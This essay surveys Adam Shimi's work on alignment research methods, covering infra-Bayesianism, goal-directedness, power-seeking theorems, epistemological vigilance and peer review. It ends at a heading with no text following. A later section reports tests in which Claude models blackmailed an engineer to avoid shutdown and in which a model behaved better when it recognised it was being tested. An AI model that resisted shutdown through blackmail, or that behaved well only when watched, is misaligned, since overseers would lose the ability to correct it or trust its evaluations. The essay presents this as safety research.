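# Adam Shimi on the epistemology of alignment research and The Compendium

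## Adam Shimi's early alignment work: explaining theories and defining goals, 2020–2021

Adam Shimi is an AI alignment researcher who mainly studies how people can gain reliable knowledge about a danger from systems that do not exist yet. He came to this question from a PhD in distributed computing, the study of how separate machines can solve a problem together by exchanging messages. Most of his doctoral work examined a formalism that others had introduced years earlier as an abstraction of the field's familiar models. He formally connected it to those models and showed what the abstraction lost, rather than producing the field's usual new algorithms or impossibility results. From 2020 he worked on alignment as an independent researcher, publishing as adamShimi on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI risk, and on the Alignment Forum, its companion site for technical work.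 In 2022 he joined Conjecture, a London AI safety company then in its first year, where he ran a research incubator called Refine. In 2024 he and four co-authors published *The Compendium*, a long argument that AI could cause human extinction.

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. When Shimi entered the field, its researchers disagreed about what to work on and what would count as a solution. Many of their central terms, including "goal" and "agent", had no settled meaning. In 2018, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied the theory of alignment, had called the work of clarifying such concepts "deconfusion". LessWrong's topic page *Deconfusion* quotes his description of it as work that lets people "think about a given topic without continuously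 accidentally spouting nonsense".

In June 2021 Shimi gave his own account of deconfusion. For him, to deconfuse an idea is to reduce it to ideas that people understand better, with an application in mind. The application determines which version of a vague idea is worth having. His signs of confusion include a word whose meaning shifts from one use to the next, and disputes in which the two sides never find the point they disagree on. Deconfusion may produce a definition, just a list of clear examples, a new set of basic terms, or a link to another field where the same idea is already clear. Shimi recognized in hindsight that his thesis had been work of this kind. He distinguished deconfusion from helping a reader who has not yet studied an existing theory, which takes a good explanation rather than new research. He spent his first two years in alignment on both explanations and definitions.

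### Infra-Bayesianism

The most demanding theory he explained was infra-Bayesianism, which starts from a weakness in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list of hypotheses about its environment, and updates the probabilities as observations come in. The usual guarantees assume that the true environment is on the list, which is called realizability. This assumption fails for an AI system acting in the world, because the world contains the system itself and other things at least as complicated, so no hypothesis the system has the resources to compute will describe the world exactly. The learner may then assign high probability to the least bad hypothesis it has and act on it, even if that hypothesis is very wrong about the outcomes that matter.

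Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, set out their answer in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). Their learner only has to find some true property of the environment, not a complete description of it. Suppose every second bit in a stream is 0 and the rest follow no pattern that the learner can compute. The learner can still hold the hypothesis "every second bit is 0", which is the set of all probability distributions with that property. It assigns no probabilities to the members of this set. It chooses the policy (a full plan of what to do after any series of observations) with the highest worst-case expected utility. Kosoy and Appel picture an adversary named Murphy who sees the policy and then picks the worst environment in the set.

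A toy example, which comes from neither Kosoy and Appel nor Shimi, illustrates the rule. The chance that a coin lands heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. A ticket that pays 10 on heads is worth at least 4, and a ticket that pays 10 on tails is worth at least 3. Someone who must pick one ticket outright should take the heads ticket. Choosing between them at random with equal odds is better. If the chance of heads is p, the random choice is worth half of 10p plus half of 10(1 − p), which is 5 for any p, and no other mixture guarantees as much. A Bayesian who settled on 0.55 would take the heads ticket, expecting 5.5, but that ticket could be worth only 4. The guarantee of 5 depends on a randomizer that Murphy cannot rig, so Kosoy and Appel treat any source of randomness as part of the environment, meaning that it may be biased or missing.

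Observations make things harder. The obvious way to update a set of distributions is to update each one separately, but this throws away the information about which of them predicted the observation better. Kosoy and Appel therefore leave each distribution scaled down by the probability it gave to what happened. Even that is not enough, as an example of theirs shows. A fair coin lands, and the learner sees it and says "heads" or "tails". In an environment named COPY, the reward is 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, the reward is 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails; when it shows heads, saying "tails" earns 1 and saying "heads" earns 0. The learner does not know which environment it is in. Saying "tails" on tails helps in COPY and costs nothing in REVERSE HEADS, so only the answer on heads remains to decide:

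| Answer when the coin shows heads | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan made in advance is to say "tails" every time. But once the coin shows heads, a learner that considers only what can still happen no longer has a reason to follow that plan. It finds the two answers equally good, since each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other.

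The added constant fixes this. Each element of the set becomes a pair (m, b), where m is the scaled measure and b is the expected utility from the branches the observation has ruled out. The value of a utility function f is the smallest m(f) + b over all pairs in the set. After heads, the constant is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS, which is the expected utility each gets from the tails branch. Adding these constants to the remaining rewards, each weighted by one half, reproduces the table, and "tails" is again the best choice. The choice after the observation now agrees with the plan made before it, which decision theorists call dynamic consistency.

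In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021), Shimi motivated the same requirement with Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard puzzle. A driver who reads people well will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if the traveller will pay on reaching town. A traveller who makes the best choice at each step will not pay once safe, so the driver leaves them there. Most theories have trouble with problems like this one, where the environment responds to a prediction of the policy. Kosoy and Appel handle them with the Nirvana trick. They write a separate environment for each policy that the predictor might expect, and add a rule that any departure from the expected policy earns the maximum reward. Murphy, who wants the reward low, therefore always picks the environment with the correct prediction. Shimi considered the resulting translation between policy-dependent and ordinary environments one of the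 theory's most important philosophical results.

His explainer contains no new results. It relates the theory to similar work, such as earlier mathematics of imprecise probability, and opens with the assumptions that motivate it. These are that experiments alone cannot guarantee alignment, that the guarantees must come from a mathematical theory, and that this should be a theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He noted that the field is divided over the need for a mathematical theory. His most useful technical step was to consider only finitely many outcomes. The original definitions rest on functional analysis, the study of infinite-dimensional spaces. In the finite case a measure is a point in ordinary space, so a reader can draw the conditions in the definition and see why most of them are there. Shimi admitted that he did not know where one of them, a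 boundedness condition, was used. Kosoy and Appel now recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* to beginners instead of their own sequence. It teaches basic reinforcement learning first and uses only plain sets of probability distributions until its last part.

An earlier explainer, *Universality Unwrapped* (August 2020), covered an idea that Paul Christiano introduced in *Towards formalizing universality*. Christiano calls a question-answering system "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. A supervisor with that property would know whatever the AI it supervises knows, including anything the AI hides. Shimi argued that Christiano's real contribution was posing universality as an open problem, rather than his partial definition of it.

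### What makes a system goal-directed

Shimi's own research in these years focused on goal-directedness, the property of a system whose behaviour fits the description "pursuing a goal". Many arguments about AI risk depend on this concept. The familiar scenarios involve a system that pursues the wrong goal, and some safety proposals try to build systems that pursue no goal. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had shown in 2018 why the standard mathematical account of goals does not explain goal-directedness. In decision theory, a goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. But any behaviour, even random twitching, maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history it produces and 0 to every other. Maximizing a utility function therefore does not distinguish goal-directed behaviour from any other behaviour.

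In January 2021 Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman published a literature review that collected what people seemed to mean by the word. They turned what they found into five tests for any proposed definition:

- The goals it allows must be narrower than the set of all utility functions, or of a different kind altogether.
- The more goal-directed a system is, the better an explanation in terms of goals should predict it, compared with a mechanical explanation.
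- Goal-directed systems should adapt when their circumstances change.
- More goal-directed systems should pursue goals over longer timescales. Shimi and his co-authors found this demand almost only among alignment researchers; psychologists and philosophers do not make it.
- A system needs only a little ability to reach its goal, since a bad chess player is still trying to win, but efficiency in moving towards the goal should rise with goal-directedness.

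The test about prediction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it that way is the best means of predicting it. The review cites an experiment in which Laurent Orseau and colleagues quantified this idea by comparing two explanations of movements in a toy world, as the output of a simple mechanism or as the choices of a planner with a goal. Their method classified running in circles as mechanical and heading straight for a particular zone as goal-directed.

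Shimi, Campolo and Collman considered two formal proposals especially promising. The first counts a system as goal-directed when maximizing some utility function is the most efficient description of it. This answers Shah's twitching example, because a utility function that spells out a whole history is no shorter than the history. The second, Kosoy's, says that a policy has goal-directed intelligence g if there is some goal for which every policy that does at least as well needs a description at least g bits longer than the goal's own description. Kosoy's definition handles efficiency well but has no requirement about long timescales.

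The method drew more criticism than the tests did. Shah doubted that a definition assembled from people's intuitions could reveal much about AI risk, and said he would choose whichever definition made the risk argument work best. Another reader wanted to look directly for a definition under which the standard risk arguments make sense, and to call those arguments wrong if none existed. Shimi acknowledged to that reader that he was betting that if the arguments succeed or fail for the cluster of meanings people actually use, they will probably do the same for any other definition. He expected them to succeed, and thought Shah was less convinced of the bet. Richard Ngo, who had written a rival list of criteria, objected that no artificial general intelligence existed to observe, so the useful definition would be one that predicts which kinds of training produce goal-directed systems. Shimi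 wanted a property that researchers could check inside a system before asking how training creates it. Ngo's point seems stronger for forecasting, because a test that requires a finished system cannot be used to predict whether anyone will build a goal-directed one.

Later formal work has not settled the matter. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues defined a measure that they can compute for a known utility function or a class of them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measure is objective, because each one measures only how well a chosen formal model fits the system. That conclusion also follows from Dennett's approach.

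Shimi had already tried to characterize goals themselves in *Locality of goals*, a June 2020 post. A goal is more local if one can check whether the system has achieved it by looking less far from the system. "My sensor reads 23" is about as local as a goal can be, "keep this room at 23 °C" is less local, and "nobody in the world dies of cancer" is hardly local at all. As a first attempt at a formula, Shimi made locality inversely proportional to the radius of the smallest ball, centred on the system, that contains everything needed to evaluate the goal. He took the intuition from distributed computing, where locality measures how far across a network a machine must gather information to compute its output.

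The distance matters for safety because it suggests which failure to expect. A system with a very local goal can satisfy it by tampering with its own sensor, which is known as wireheading. A system whose goal lies far out in the world has a reason to gather resources and stay switched on. Shimi described the proposal as far from a formalization, and a reader's comments raised three problems with it. The radius depends on accidents, since someone could move the room to another continent. A goal about one vase on the far side of the galaxy has the same radius as a goal about the entire galaxy. And a system can check any goal only through its own inputs and memory, so every goal looks local from the system's point of view. These objections rule out the single number as a measure, but they leave intact the rough contrast between goals about a signal and goals about the world, which the safety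 argument depended on.

### Power-seeking over several choices

Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this idea mathematically for reinforcement learning. They used a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

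Shimi summarized the result in *Power-seeking for successive choices* (2021) before extending it. Turner and his colleagues start with any probability distribution over reward functions and shuffle which states receive which rewards in every possible way. They call the resulting collection of distributions an orbit. If one action leaves more options open than another, optimal policies take the first action for most of the orbit. An option here is, roughly, a long-run pattern of states the system can end up in. If the first action leaves n times as many options open, optimal policies take it for at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit. The theorem doesn't determine which action is optimal for any particular reward function, but it shows that the exceptions are a minority that shrinks as n grows.

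A system that gains and keeps power has to make many such choices in a row, and Shimi asked whether the shares for single choices can simply be multiplied together. He worked through two small cases. In the first, at least 3/4 of the orbit favours keeping options open at the first choice, and at least 2/3 of that part does so again at the second. Multiplying gives 1/2. The second case is the same except that both ways of giving up options lead to a single state, which he labelled "death". A policy that aims for that state can reach it by either route, so nothing in the orbit rules out keeping options open at the first choice. The share there becomes 1, and the combined figure is 2/3. Both results match the share of end states that lie beyond the second choice, which is two of four in the first case and two of three in the second.

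When every exit along the way leads to a different state, each further choice lowers the share of reward functions for which an optimal policy stays on the power-seeking path, but further chances to shut down do not lower that share if they all lead to the same shutdown state. Shimi had not yet written a proof, and his argument covers only long-run average reward. When rewards collected along the way also count, one route to the shutdown state may be better than another, and the simple analysis fails.

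A commenter named Ofer disputed the basis of the summary. He pointed out that one action leaving more options open than another is not enough for the theorems to apply, because they require an exact symmetry between the sets of outcomes that the two actions make available. In environments with randomness, a probability on one side with no match on the other breaks this symmetry, so the theorems almost never apply. Others replied that nearly symmetric environments should nearly obey the theorems. This is plausible, but they sketched an argument for it without proving it.

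Both results also concern optimal policies, which training need not produce. Turner and Tadepalli themselves noted in 2022 that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward, and that the real world is not fully observable. They proved power-seeking tendencies for a wider range of systems using a weaker condition, "retargetability", which depends on how readily a change of target redirects a decision-making process. Developers also choose the reward function they train on rather than drawing it at random from an orbit, so a result about most reward functions may not hold for theirs. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad questioned the use of such theorems to support the claim that AI will disempower humanity.

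### The traps of formalization

By August 2021, Shimi distrusted part of his method. He wrote that people with his background are drawn to mathematics because it looks more like real research than discussion does, and that this leads to two mistakes. One is to rush to an ad hoc definition and study it without checking that it captures the idea. Shimi said he had done this in his recent formalization of goal-directedness, as fellow researcher John Wentworth had pointed out to him. He also withdrew an earlier claim that he could clarify the concept without looking at its applications. The other mistake is to judge a definition by its elegance or generality, as a mathematician might, rather than by its accuracy. Most of the successful clarifications he knew of in alignment used simple mathematics, with infra-Bayesianism a possible exception.

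As remedies, Shimi suggested that a researcher imagine the new definition has failed and look for the reason, or build several toy models that contradict one another. Wentworth advised starting from one application at a time and expecting to need at least three before a concept becomes clear. Shimi added that people from philosophy or the social sciences probably need the opposite encouragement, to write down more models. A reader objected that a complete clarification will, almost by definition, admit a natural formalization. Shimi could accept that, since his complaint was about formalizing too early.

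He later came to doubt that all of the danger came from AI systems' goals. In a forum comment, he reviewed a scenario by Andrew Critch in which competition between automated companies gradually pushes people aside, although no single system sets out to take over. Shimi ranked the post among the most important on AI risk because it brought out an easily missed feature of the problem: "It is not about agency." Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that most of the problem is about agency and that the scenario distracts from it.

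## How research on a problem that has not yet appeared can produce knowledge, 2021–2022

In August 2021, the same month he warned against formalizing too early, Shimi also divided alignment research into conceptual and applied work in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021). He defined conceptual research as clarifying what the problem is (the deconfusion he had been doing himself) and looking for approaches to it. Applied research tests these ideas in experiments and adapts existing fields, such as reinforcement learning, to alignment. He argued that neither could succeed alone, because people with only conceptual work would know what to do but could not put it into practice in time, while people with only applied work could build and inspect models but would have no principled idea of what to watch out for.

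Shimi had a practical reason for distinguishing conceptual from applied alignment research. In 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made up almost the whole field, and its work was conceptual. By 2021 applied research had far more people, papers and prestige, partly because it uses skills that universities teach. Machine learning conferences accepted applied work but almost never conceptual work. Shimi admitted that frustration had led him to call conceptual work "real alignment research" in conversation, although he did not believe that applied work was fake.

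Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked whether software experiments on entirely new foundations for AI would count as applied or conceptual research. Shimi answered that he was dividing research, not researchers, so the experiments are applied and the thinking around them is conceptual. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, suggested that the difference might instead be that conceptual researchers talk openly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the intellectual work that humans can do, while applied researchers study existing algorithms and hope the results will scale. Shimi agreed that the two groups look like that, but thought the difference in methods mattered too. He counted one of Byrnes's posts as conceptual even though much of it was about existing algorithms.

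### Borrowing from theoretical computer science

In October 2021 Shimi considered how either kind of research can produce knowledge. He compared alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. Nobody can collect data on such a disease or try a drug on it. Scientists normally model something, predict what it will do and check the prediction, while engineers build the best thing they can, see how it fails and correct it. Alignment researchers can do both with today's AI systems, but they also have to argue that the results carry over to the systems they worry about. Shimi claimed that the usual methods work so well in other fields that people can use them without thinking about why they work, but that alignment researchers need to think about why. He did not conclude that experiments are useless, and he rewrote a draft that gave this impression.

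Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist, wondered how different alignment research is from everyday science, since people in his field are often unsure which experiment to do next, or even what the right questions are. Shimi agreed that most disciplines, including the natural sciences, use many more methods than "predict and test". But he thought alignment was unusual because neither the problem nor the technology exists yet, and that its possible urgency made it more important to be clear about methods. The closest comparison he could find in Shai's field was trying to cure a human brain disease with access only to the brains of very old species in our evolutionary lineage. By that comparison, alignment differs from neuroscience in degree, since neuroscientists who work on animals also have to argue that their results apply to people.

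Shimi used the term "epistemic strategy" for a way of getting from an argument, proof or experiment to knowledge about the world. He looked for such strategies in theoretical computer science, the study of what computers can compute and with what resources, because its researchers are good at extracting knowledge from unlikely places. One of his examples concerns the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. It runs fast in practice, although on some inputs its running time grows exponentially. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this difference with smoothed analysis. For each input, they averaged the running time over small random changes to that input, and then took the worst of these averages. The result stays low because the bad inputs are isolated, so a small random change to one usually produces an input that the algorithm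 solves quickly.

Shimi read the power-seeking theorems of Turner and his colleagues in the same way. Here the peaks are the goals that give a system no reason to seek power, which are the goals developers want. Shimi took their rarity as a sign that power-seeking is hard to avoid. The analogy is looser than he made it sound, because random noise moves an input only slightly, whereas shuffling the rewards between states can produce a very different goal. The theorems show that goals that give no reason to seek power are a minority, but not that a developer who aims for one and narrowly misses will end up with a power-seeking system.

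His next example was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to diverge from what people really want once they optimize hard for it. Someone who puts on running shoes only to run could use "shoes put on" as a measure of running, but anyone who maximized that number would put shoes on all day instead of running. Critics object that the law assumes a fixed true objective, while human values change. Shimi answered with a reduction, the standard way of comparing the difficulty of two problems. If running 5 km is impossible for someone, so is a marathon. Likewise, if hitting a fixed target is hard, hitting a moving one should be at least as hard. He acknowledged that people dispute this last step. They have reason to, because the moving target may be easier to hit if people's values drift towards whatever an AI system gives them.

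Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system's competence does not determine its goals. Shimi compared it to the "barriers" in complexity theory, proofs that certain techniques cannot by themselves settle whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable. A barrier lets researchers dismiss a whole family of attempts. Similarly, the thesis lets them dismiss any argument that a sufficiently competent AI will be aligned simply because it understands what people want. Bostrom allowed exceptions, since some goals may require a minimum of competence. Shimi thought these exceptions mattered only if they made it possible again to argue that competence leads to good values.

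### Taking one argument apart

Shimi then analysed individual arguments in more detail, including Byrnes's argument that every alignment proposal involves trade-offs between safety and capability, so critics should ask how bad a proposal's trade-offs are rather than reject it for having any. Byrnes supported this with a list of examples. Shimi pointed out that they were places where a trade-off can enter any proposal, such as testing before release, human supervision, access to money and the internet, and obedience to laws and norms. They therefore seem to support a general claim better than examples of individual proposals would. The argument applies to real systems because the developers of any advanced AI will have to decide how much of each to allow or require. For example, some testing makes a system both safer and more capable, but beyond a certain point more testing improves only safety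 and takes more time and money.

Byrnes had stated, but hardly argued, that every proposal must involve at least one of these trade-offs. To supply the argument, Shimi drew on advice about impossibility proofs from Nancy Lynch, a theorist of distributed computing. She recommended alternating between trying to prove that something is impossible and trying to do it, because each failed attempt at one gives insight into the other. A counterexample to Byrnes would be a system for which everyone agrees that no more safety work is worth doing. Shimi saw two ways this could happen. Further checks might be useless, for instance because the system deceives people too well for any test to catch it, but people would then face the trade-off when deciding whether to build or release the system at all. Or everyone might be certain that the scheme works, which Shimi considered wildly improbable.

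Because the steps are explicit, critics can challenge each one. The four places might be typical of only one kind of proposal, or there might be a third way to escape the trade-off. Shimi also dismissed universal certainty based only on a judgement about how confident people are likely to be, so his argument supports "almost always" better than "always". He did not present the argument as a proof, since nobody can yet formalize its terms.

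Another of these analyses concerned the selection theorems John Wentworth hoped to find, which would show that a process like training or evolution favours systems with a particular internal structure. Shimi thought this would restore some of the guarantees of ordinary science, because researchers would know something about how the technology works before they had it. Wentworth liked the summary and added that such theorems would make a lot of experimental work possible.

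### Six assumptions to watch

By June 2022 Shimi was at Conjecture and had widened the question from single arguments to the habits of thought behind them. Shimi (2022), *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, takes its title from a term in sociology that Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron, in *Le métier de sociologue*, had borrowed from the philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard. Epistemological vigilance means constantly stating and questioning the assumptions behind one's concepts, models and experiments. A researcher lacks it if they ask children to sort their games into three categories chosen in advance, then treat the result as confirmation of the categories. A random survey can also mislead, though less obviously, because picking people at random destroys any information about who knows whom.

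Shimi listed six assumptions that usually serve scientists and engineers well but that alignment researchers should not take for granted. Most of his reasons involve strong "optimization", by which he meant the power to work things out and push the world towards chosen outcomes.

Boundedness is the assumption that the quantities in a problem have limits that one can estimate. Cryptographers typically assume that an attacker can perform only a limited amount of computation, and none of their familiar tools would work against an attacker without that limit. No one knows a useful limit on how much optimization an AI could apply. Assuming a bound because it makes a proof work is, in Shimi's words, "not an argument, just a wish". He accepted three responses: solving the problem without a bound, finding a real bound that is low enough, or imposing one on the system.

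Alignment researchers lacked direct access, the ability to experiment on the thing being studied, because the systems they worried about did not yet exist. Geologists and archaeologists face a similar difficulty with the past. Waiting to study the systems until they arrive depends on iterability, the assumption that it is safe to try, fail and try again. Shimi's example was the Apollo programme, in which engines blew up and metal warped under simulated space conditions until the engineers had fixed what broke. A powerful AI pursuing the wrong outcome might leave nobody able to try again.

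Shimi used the term "relaxed ergodicity" for the assumption that one can estimate a system's future behaviour by averaging over what it might do now. This works for many properties of gas molecules in a box. But strong optimization makes improbable states of the world probable, so an average over present behaviour gives almost no weight to the states that matter most.

Closedness is the assumption that one can study a phenomenon in isolation or in a simplified setting. In computer security, an attacker may learn a secret through a side channel, such as a processor's power consumption, that the mathematical description of the code leaves out. Shimi expected a strong optimizer to use side channels too, so a simplified model could hide the problem it was meant to reveal.

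The last assumption, which he called Newtonian, is that a system responds to interventions in a straightforward way, so one can predict their effects. His counterexample is cancer. A drug that blocks some of a tumour's signalling pathways may fail to kill the tumour because it comes to rely on the others. An AI that deceives its overseers would be another case, because a correction might change how it pursues its goal without changing the goal.

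The failure of one assumption can undermine another. Without a bound on capability, a failed first attempt could be arbitrarily bad, which makes iteration unsafe. Researchers then cannot wait for direct access and must work before the systems exist. Open environments and non-Newtonian reactions add ways for the future to differ from the present, which weakens relaxed ergodicity. Shimi did not think that questioning any one assumption was unique to alignment, but he thought that having to question all six at once was. He credited most of the content to earlier writers such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder.

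He wanted readers to question each assumption and to argue for any they thought held. He did not ask them to accept that the assumptions fail. A separate appendix gives Conjecture's much stronger position, that each assumption will break by default, so researchers must either solve alignment without it or force some version of it to hold. The examples support the call for vigilance better than they support the appendix. Cancer and side-channel attacks show that such assumptions can fail, but not that all of them will fail for AI.

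Readers had the most trouble with the name "Newtonian", which Shimi had said he was least happy with. Robert Kirk asked whether it referred to complex systems in general, whose reactions are hard to predict, or to the narrower idea that a strong optimizer will find whichever path remains open. Shimi replied that it referred to the assumption that one can predict the result of an intervention without understanding the internal mechanism in detail. Kirk suggested "simple dynamics" or "predictable dynamics", both of which fit that definition better. Another reader, who had at first thought the list described Shimi's own beliefs, proposed naming the difficulties instead, with names such as "unboundedness" and "lack of direct access".

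One reader raised a more substantial objection about the power of superintelligence, arguing that engineers have already optimized the world heavily and that a superintelligence may not be able to do much that ordinary humans cannot. The reply was that speed would be enough to make an AI dangerous, if it could work out in a year or two what people would need a century to discover and defend against. This is a good answer, but it supports the worry about iteration more than the one about boundedness, because an AI that outruns its opponents may still be bounded.

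### Unbounded atomic optimization

In July 2022, Shimi summarized much of the list in one phrase, "unbounded atomic optimization", in Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment*. "Optimization" means pushing the physical world into a particular set of states. "Unbounded" means finite but without a known limit. "Atomic" comes from distributed computing, where other processes can never observe an atomic operation half done, and Shimi used it for anything that people cannot interrupt in practice. The two adjectives correspond to the failures of boundedness and iterability, and strong optimization strains the last three assumptions on the list.

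The phrase is meant to be neutral between scenarios. An AI may be impossible to interrupt because it improves itself very quickly, or because stopping it would require a worldwide agreement that nobody can reach, as in Critch's story of competing automated companies. Shimi was frustrated by people who dismissed AI risk because they found one particular story implausible. A claim that covers all the stories is at least as probable as any one of them, though that does not make it probable. Shimi accepted that the danger also depends on what the system is aiming for.

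His example of a dangerous aim is the ordinary one of producing 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, about twice the output he gave for the time. A system could reach this target without taking over anything. But if it must reach the target with near certainty and never fall below it, additional optimization goes into removing whatever might interfere, eventually including people. He uses the same abstraction to distinguish aligning an AI from aligning a society, which changes slowly enough for people to correct problems, just as cathedral builders could watch cracks appear over decades and repair them.

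Shimi conceded that the idea assumes the problem is hard. If capability rises slowly enough from one AI system to the next, people may be able to adapt in between, and the optimization is no longer atomic. He suspected this was wishful thinking but did not refute it.

A companion piece, Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), applies vigilance to any claim that solving one subproblem perfectly would solve alignment. It examines what happens if the solution is good but imperfect. For example, complete insight into an AI's internal workings might let people catch every dangerous plan, but with partial insight they could miss the plan that matters.

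### The 2022 claims against later evidence

Researchers can now experiment on AI agents that misbehave in tests, so they have regained some direct access. They can also iterate. The AI company Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how the company looked for the cause and changed its training. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and compared several kinds of additional training:

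| Additional training data | Approximate size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in situations like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also explain the ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data looked much less like the test than the refusals did, but it worked as well as a set 28 times its size and produced the best overall result on a broader automated audit. This counts against the claim that lessons never carry over. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Its low blackmail rate in the test was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere,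 as Shimi's doubts about relaxed ergodicity would suggest.

Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, gave a less encouraging result. The model answered questions about its own beliefs differently from questions about Claude's. Kutasov and colleagues took this to mean that the model does not fully identify with the Claude persona. The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

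None of this settles Conjecture's claim about iteration. Anthropic could correct the blackmail because it happened in a fictional test and did no harm, and Kutasov and colleagues wrote that models were not yet capable enough for such failures to be catastrophic. They saw improvements in every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards but had no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. Shimi's warning was about a system powerful enough that its first failure cannot be undone. Successful iteration on weaker systems shows that developers can learn from failures they survive, and it gives them more knowledge to draw on before they build such a system.

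There is more direct evidence about how a system reacts to being studied. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0%. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the model had realized it was being tested. For the pre-release audit, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of the test.

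The drop to 0% is close to what Shimi was trying to describe with "Newtonian". Developers who train a model and see its score improve may have changed its behaviour in general, or only when it suspects a test, and they cannot tell which from the score alone. A model may suspect a test and still behave the same way, so suspicion alone does not show that a result is misleading. To find out, evaluators have to change the suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes with it. That requires some understanding of the mechanism inside the model, which they would not need if the Newtonian assumption held.

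## Changing how alignment research is done: reviews, Refine and the study of methods, 2021–2026

Shimi wrote his essays on method for researchers examining their own arguments. Over the same years, he also tried to change the conditions they worked in, starting with how they got criticism.

### Feedback and peer review

In January 2021 he proposed a specialist journal in *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*. Some alignment research was hard to publish at machine learning conferences, and he suspected that referees who accepted it seldom considered whether it helped with alignment. Work that appeared only on the Alignment Forum rarely got detailed criticism. The best feedback was in private documents that other readers never saw, and newcomers without contacts could not get such feedback.

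The journal would have an editor from each large alignment group and perhaps some independent researchers. At least one referee for each paper would come from a different part of the field. Authors would have to explain how their work could help align AI, and separately assess whether publishing it might be dangerous. The journal would publish signed reviews alongside the papers. Shimi thought anonymity was impossible in such a small field, since by the end of his PhD he could usually work out who had refereed his papers. He didn't expect the journal to create pressure to publish, because that pressure comes from employers and funders, and none of the big alignment institutions was pushing for publications.

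Most of the objections were about prestige. One commenter, Ryan, argued that a journal exists mainly to certify quality, which a new one cannot do until people respect it. Conferences were meanwhile becoming friendlier to safety papers. He thought a journal might make sense in one and a half to three years if certain conditions were met, one being that more than 20 great papers a year were failing to get into the top AI venues. He put the figure at the time at about two. Another reader pointed out that alignment researchers often choose a subject because universities neglect it, so an academic-style journal would be an attempt to give prestige to work that researchers had deliberately done where there was none. Others wanted a textbook instead. Shimi replied that the field was still nearly all exploration, with very little settled enough for a textbook.

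As a first step that avoided the prestige problem, Shimi suggested a review system on the Alignment Forum in which authors would spend tokens to request reviews from volunteers. He then tried reviewing on a small scale with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, who posts as Gyrodiot. The three picked forum posts and reviewed them as journal referees might.

One was Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, from March 2021. Kokotajlo imagined that people in 2020 had a trillion times more computing power (twelve orders of magnitude, or "OOMs"). He sketched five things they could build with the techniques they already had, including an enormous language model and a simulation of evolution, and thought it very likely that at least one would transform the world. He used this to argue for short timelines, reasoning that anyone confident that twelve orders of magnitude would be enough should also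 take seriously the chance that a much smaller increase would be, and that developers might reach that fairly soon. The reviewers first judged the post on its own assumptions and then asked how far those assumptions made it relevant to the field. The questions differ because all five projects could be convincing and the forecast still wrong, for example if computing power grew more slowly than Kokotajlo expected.

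The review project stayed small, and the journal did not appear in the period Ryan had suggested. In 2026 Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a separate journal in *An alignment journal coming soon*. They describe much the same gap as Shimi, and they also want reviews to carry the referee's name. But they plan to pay referees, because they see reviewing as a public good that individuals have little reason to provide. Shimi had treated it as a normal part of belonging to a research community, and the shortage of reviews since then suggests that this was not enough incentive. They will start with theoretical and conceptual work and eventually aim to publish papers within about a month of submission. The journal had funding for its first year and was expected to open for submissions in April 2026 at the earliest.

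### Productive mistakes and Refine

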